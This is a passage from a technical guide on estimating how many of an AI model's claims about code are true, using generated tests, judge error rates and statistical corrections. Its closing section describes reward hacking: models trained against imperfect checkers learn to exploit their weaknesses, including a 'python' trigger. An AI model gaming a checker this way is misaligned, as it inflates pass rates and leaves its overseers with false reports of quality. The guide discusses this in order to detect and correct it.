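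The early steps should flag tests without deleting them or sending them back for revision. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studied a system that translates arguments into formal statements and revises each one until it passes eight checks. The paper proved that a correct translation can become wrong only if a check mistakenly rejects it and so triggers another revision. Removing one of the checks made the results worse on a set of mathematical problems but not on a set of everyday inferences. Whether an extra check helps therefore depends on how often it errs on the kind of material being checked.

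### When the methods disagree

Most disagreements are about either what the test does, which can be settled by running it, or what the claim means, which a person has to decide.

Suppose the judge calls T1 faithful, but T1 passes on M1 and so accepts its output, [1, 2, 3]. If a person confirms that the claim forbids this list, the judge was wrong. If the violating program had returned the same list as `dedupe`, the scenario would be at fault.

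The judge may also call a test too strong even though every permitted variant passes it. The judge's counterexample can settle whether the judge is right in the same way, and if so, the auditor gains a useful variant. If two people still disagree about what the claim allows, the claim belongs in the ambiguous group.

A vote among several judges is a poor way to break a tie because judges can share the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten other judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors.

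### From the pass rate to the share of true claims

Let *d* be the chance that a test fails when its claim is false, *f* the chance that it fails when its claim is true, and *p* the share of claims that are true. The auditor estimates *d* and *f* by running the translator's tests for claims that people have already labelled true or false.

A test can pass because the claim is true and the test raised no false alarm, or because the claim is false and the test missed it. Adding the two gives the pass rate, and rearranging gives *p*:

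```
pass rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)
          = (1 − d) + p(d − f)

p = (pass rate − (1 − d)) / (d − f)
```

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

As an illustration, take *d* = 0.80, *f* = 0.10 and a pass rate of 0.62. These are invented numbers, and so are the rates in the later examples unless a study is named. The formula gives *p* = (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60. For 1,000 claims, the expected counts are:

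| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| **Claim false** | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| **Total** | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

A passing claim is true with probability 540/620 = 0.87, and a failing claim is false with probability 320/380 = 0.84.

The pass rate of 0.62 is close to the true share of 0.60 only because the 80 wrong passes nearly cancel the 60 wrong fails. With the same translator, the pass rate would be 34% if 20% of the claims were true, and 86.5% if 95% were true.

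The meaning of a single verdict also depends on *p*, for the same reason that a judge's rejections mean less as the translator improves. If about 8% of claims were false, as in the *CASCADE* dataset, the probability that a failing claim is false would be 0.41 instead of 0.84.

### Why a benchmark's false-alarm rate is not *f*

A benchmark may count a false alarm if a test rejects any of several correct programs, but a user runs the test on one program. If a test independently had a 10% chance of rejecting each of three correct programs, it would reject at least one 27% of the time.

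The choice of rate changes the estimate of *p*. Zhong and colleagues measured a rate of 21% for GPT-5.6-sol over all the correct programs and 4% on the original implementation alone. With *d* = 0.80 and a pass rate of 0.62, the first rate gives *p* = 0.71 and the second gives 0.55. Even 4% is probably too low for a translator that works without the code, because the agents in that study had seen the implementation.

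Using the benchmark's detection rate to estimate *d* has a similar problem, because the benchmark's violations were chosen to be subtle. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges that monitor transaction agents, describes another mismatch. The judge's detection rate was per defect pattern, but the rate being corrected was per conversation turn, so the correction gave only a rough estimate of the true rate.

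To avoid this, the auditor should measure *d* and *f* as the system will use the tests, with one program and the same rule for crashes. If crashes count as no verdict, *p* describes only the claims that received a verdict.

### Uncertainty in *d* and *f*

Small errors in *d* and *f* can change the estimate of *p* considerably. The table gives estimates for a fixed pass rate of 0.62.

| | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0.10 | *f* = 0.20 |
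|---|---|---|---|
| ***d* = 0.70** | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ***d* = 0.80** | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ***d* = 0.90** | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the sources of uncertainty. Let *r* be the pass rate, *n* the number of claims tested, and *m₀* and *m₁* the numbers of labelled false and true claims. Then:

```
variance of p ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² d(1 − d)/m₀ + p² f(1 − f)/m₁ ] / (d − f)²
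```

With 1,000 tested claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the 95% interval for the example is roughly 0.52 to 0.68. Testing an unlimited number of claims would only narrow it to 0.53 to 0.67, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

If people labelled 200 randomly chosen claims and ignored the tests, the interval would also be about 0.53 to 0.67, so this translator would save no labelling if the auditor only needed to estimate *p* once. It becomes worthwhile if the auditor can reuse *d* and *f* for later explanations, or if users need a verdict on each claim. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences. Using the labels to answer the question directly would have been more precise than using any of the judges.

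The variance formula treats claims as independent, which is wrong when several concern the same program. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new set of papers with replacement, drew new values for the two error rates from their sampling distributions, and applied the correction. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An auditor can do the same but resample programs instead of papers, and should also resample the labelled claims by program.

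The estimate becomes useless as *d* approaches *f*, because the formula divides by their difference. If *d* were 0.55 and *f* were 0.45, the same numbers of claims and labels would give an interval from 0 to 1. If *d* equals *f*, tests fail equally often for true and false claims, so we can't estimate the share of claims that are true, however many tests we run.

An estimate below 0 or above 1 may be due to chance, but it can also mean that *d* and *f* do not fit these claims. A pass rate of 100% is another warning sign, because the formula then returns 1 or more regardless of the true value. In *Catching One in Five*, a judge reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the correction could not recover any of them.

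### Comparing two explaining models

An auditor who measures *d* and *f* on one model's claims and uses them for two models can get a badly wrong comparison of their explanations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions and the first was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw verdicts put the first model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared rates did not fit both models because the judge was much worse at recognising the first model's wrong answers than the second's.

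Using separate error rates for each model removed the misleading confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimator got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, at about 15 points. It starts from the share of correct answers in the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust that share. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels.

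The choice of estimator affects which claims to label. PPI++ needs labels for a random sample of the explanations under study. The Rogan–Gladen correction also works if the labelled set has similar numbers of true and false claims, as long as *d* and *f* are the same in that set as in the explanations under study. Fiedler recommends reporting *d* − *f* for each model, with an interval, before making any comparison.

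### Several tests for one claim

A translator can write several tests for one claim, as in document testing. Kang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the results. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

```
odds after testing = p/(1 − p) × ((1 − f)/(1 − d))^passes × (f/d)^fails
```

In the example, the odds start at 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Each pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, and each fail divides them by 8.

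| Results | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 passes | 137 | 0.99 |
| 2 passes, 1 fail | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| 1 pass, 2 fails | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the third row, a person should read the failing test before accepting a probability of 0.79, because the claim is false if that test is faithful.

These results hold only if the tests err independently. If the translator instead misreads the claim once and puts the same misreading into all three tests, they will always give the same result. Three passes then provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.87. If half of the errors came from a shared misreading and half were independent, three passes would give a probability of about 0.92.

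The auditor can avoid assuming independence by measuring the share of labelled true claims and the share of labelled false claims that pass all three tests. The ratio of these shares replaces the factor for three passes in the formula. With independent errors, only 0.8% of false claims would pass all three tests, so a few passes among 100 labelled false claims would suggest that the tests share errors.

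The formula applies to tests of one claim and should not be used to pool the tests for a whole explanation. Kang and colleagues scored each comment as its number of passes minus *w* times its number of fails. With the illustrative rates, Bayes' rule gives a *w* of about 1.4. The expression for *w* printed in the paper is the reciprocal of what its derivation implies. In their experiment, though, the score worked best with *w* above 10. They attribute this to their labeling rule, under which a comment was inaccurate if any statement in it was false, no matter how many tests of the other statements passed.

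For the same reason, an explanation can be unreliable even when all its claims pass. If it makes five claims and each passes one test, the chance that all five are true is 0.87⁵, or about one half, assuming the claims are true or false independently.

### Why tests from one translator share errors

Tests for the same claim rely on the same interpretation of it, and they tend to use similar inputs because the same translator chooses them. If the translator is given faulty code, it can copy the fault into every test. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 37% to 57% of the tests that endorsed a fault expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. A translator given a program that raises an error may therefore treat the error as intended in test after test.

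In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a rough measure of the loss. If the average correlation between test results is ρ, then *n* tests are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three tests are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. When the researchers added random inputs for programming problems, the share of wrong programs they detected levelled off below 100%. They also found that programs written by language models passed the models' own tests much more easily than the official ones. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* likewise reports only a weak relationship between the number of generated tests and the share of real bugs they find.

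Using several models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that, on one dataset, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

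Unclear wording can mislead different models in the same way. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs from one specification. They had coding agents write 48 programs, using various models and three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

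None of these studies measured how often several tests written from one claim are wrong together, so the idea that translators behave similarly is an inference. A reasonable precaution is to have different models interpret the claim separately, each starting from the original sentence, and to check the claim for ambiguity before adding more tests.

### Using the result as a reward

Developers may want to train the explaining model by rewarding it whenever a claim passes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with an unreliable checker and found that whether the model improves or gets worse depends on the quantity called *d* − *f* here. When *d* − *f* is positive, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments that added random errors to the rewards for Python programs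 matched this prediction. Wrong passes did more harm than wrong rejections, however. According to Gupta and Joshi, models in that study scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With *d* − *f* at 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong passes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* builds the correction into the reward itself.

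This 2025 paper subtracts the rate of wrong passes from each reward and divides by *d* − *f*. In the example, a pass would earn 1.14 and a fail −0.29, and the average reward would equal *p*. When the researchers added random errors at fixed rates, models trained on the corrected rewards came close to those trained on clean rewards.

Random errors are easier to handle because a model can't learn to cause them. But a translator's errors are likely to depend on the kind of claim. Suppose the translator detects 90% of false claims about return values but only 30% of false claims about side effects. False claims about side effects then earn a reward 70% of the time, compared with 10% for false claims about return values. Training will tend to favour false claims about side effects, and the correction won't prevent this because it gives every pass the same value.

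The pass rate can then rise while the explanations get worse. In this example, five sixths of the false claims concern return values before training and only one third do afterwards, while *f* stays at 0.10:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True share of claims, *p* | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| *d* | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Estimate of *p* using the old *d* | 0.60 | 0.66 |

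An auditor who kept the old value of *d* would report a six-point improvement even though the share of true claims had fallen by twenty points.

No study has measured this drift in models trained to explain code, so the example is an inference from other kinds of training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker for arithmetic answers wrongly accepted any that contained the trigger "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. A trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited, so a weakness has to work often enough for a model to learn it. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If *d* fell to 0.17 while *f* stayed at 0.10, the difference would be only 0.07, and the pass rate would be almost useless for estimating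 *p*.

The auditor should measure *d* and *f* again during training, using newly labelled claims from the current explanations, and report them separately for each kind of claim. Keeping a second translator's tests out of the reward also helps. If the pass rate rises on the rewarded tests but not on the others, the explaining model is probably exploiting the first translator's weaknesses. A rise on both is less conclusive, because the translators may share weaknesses.
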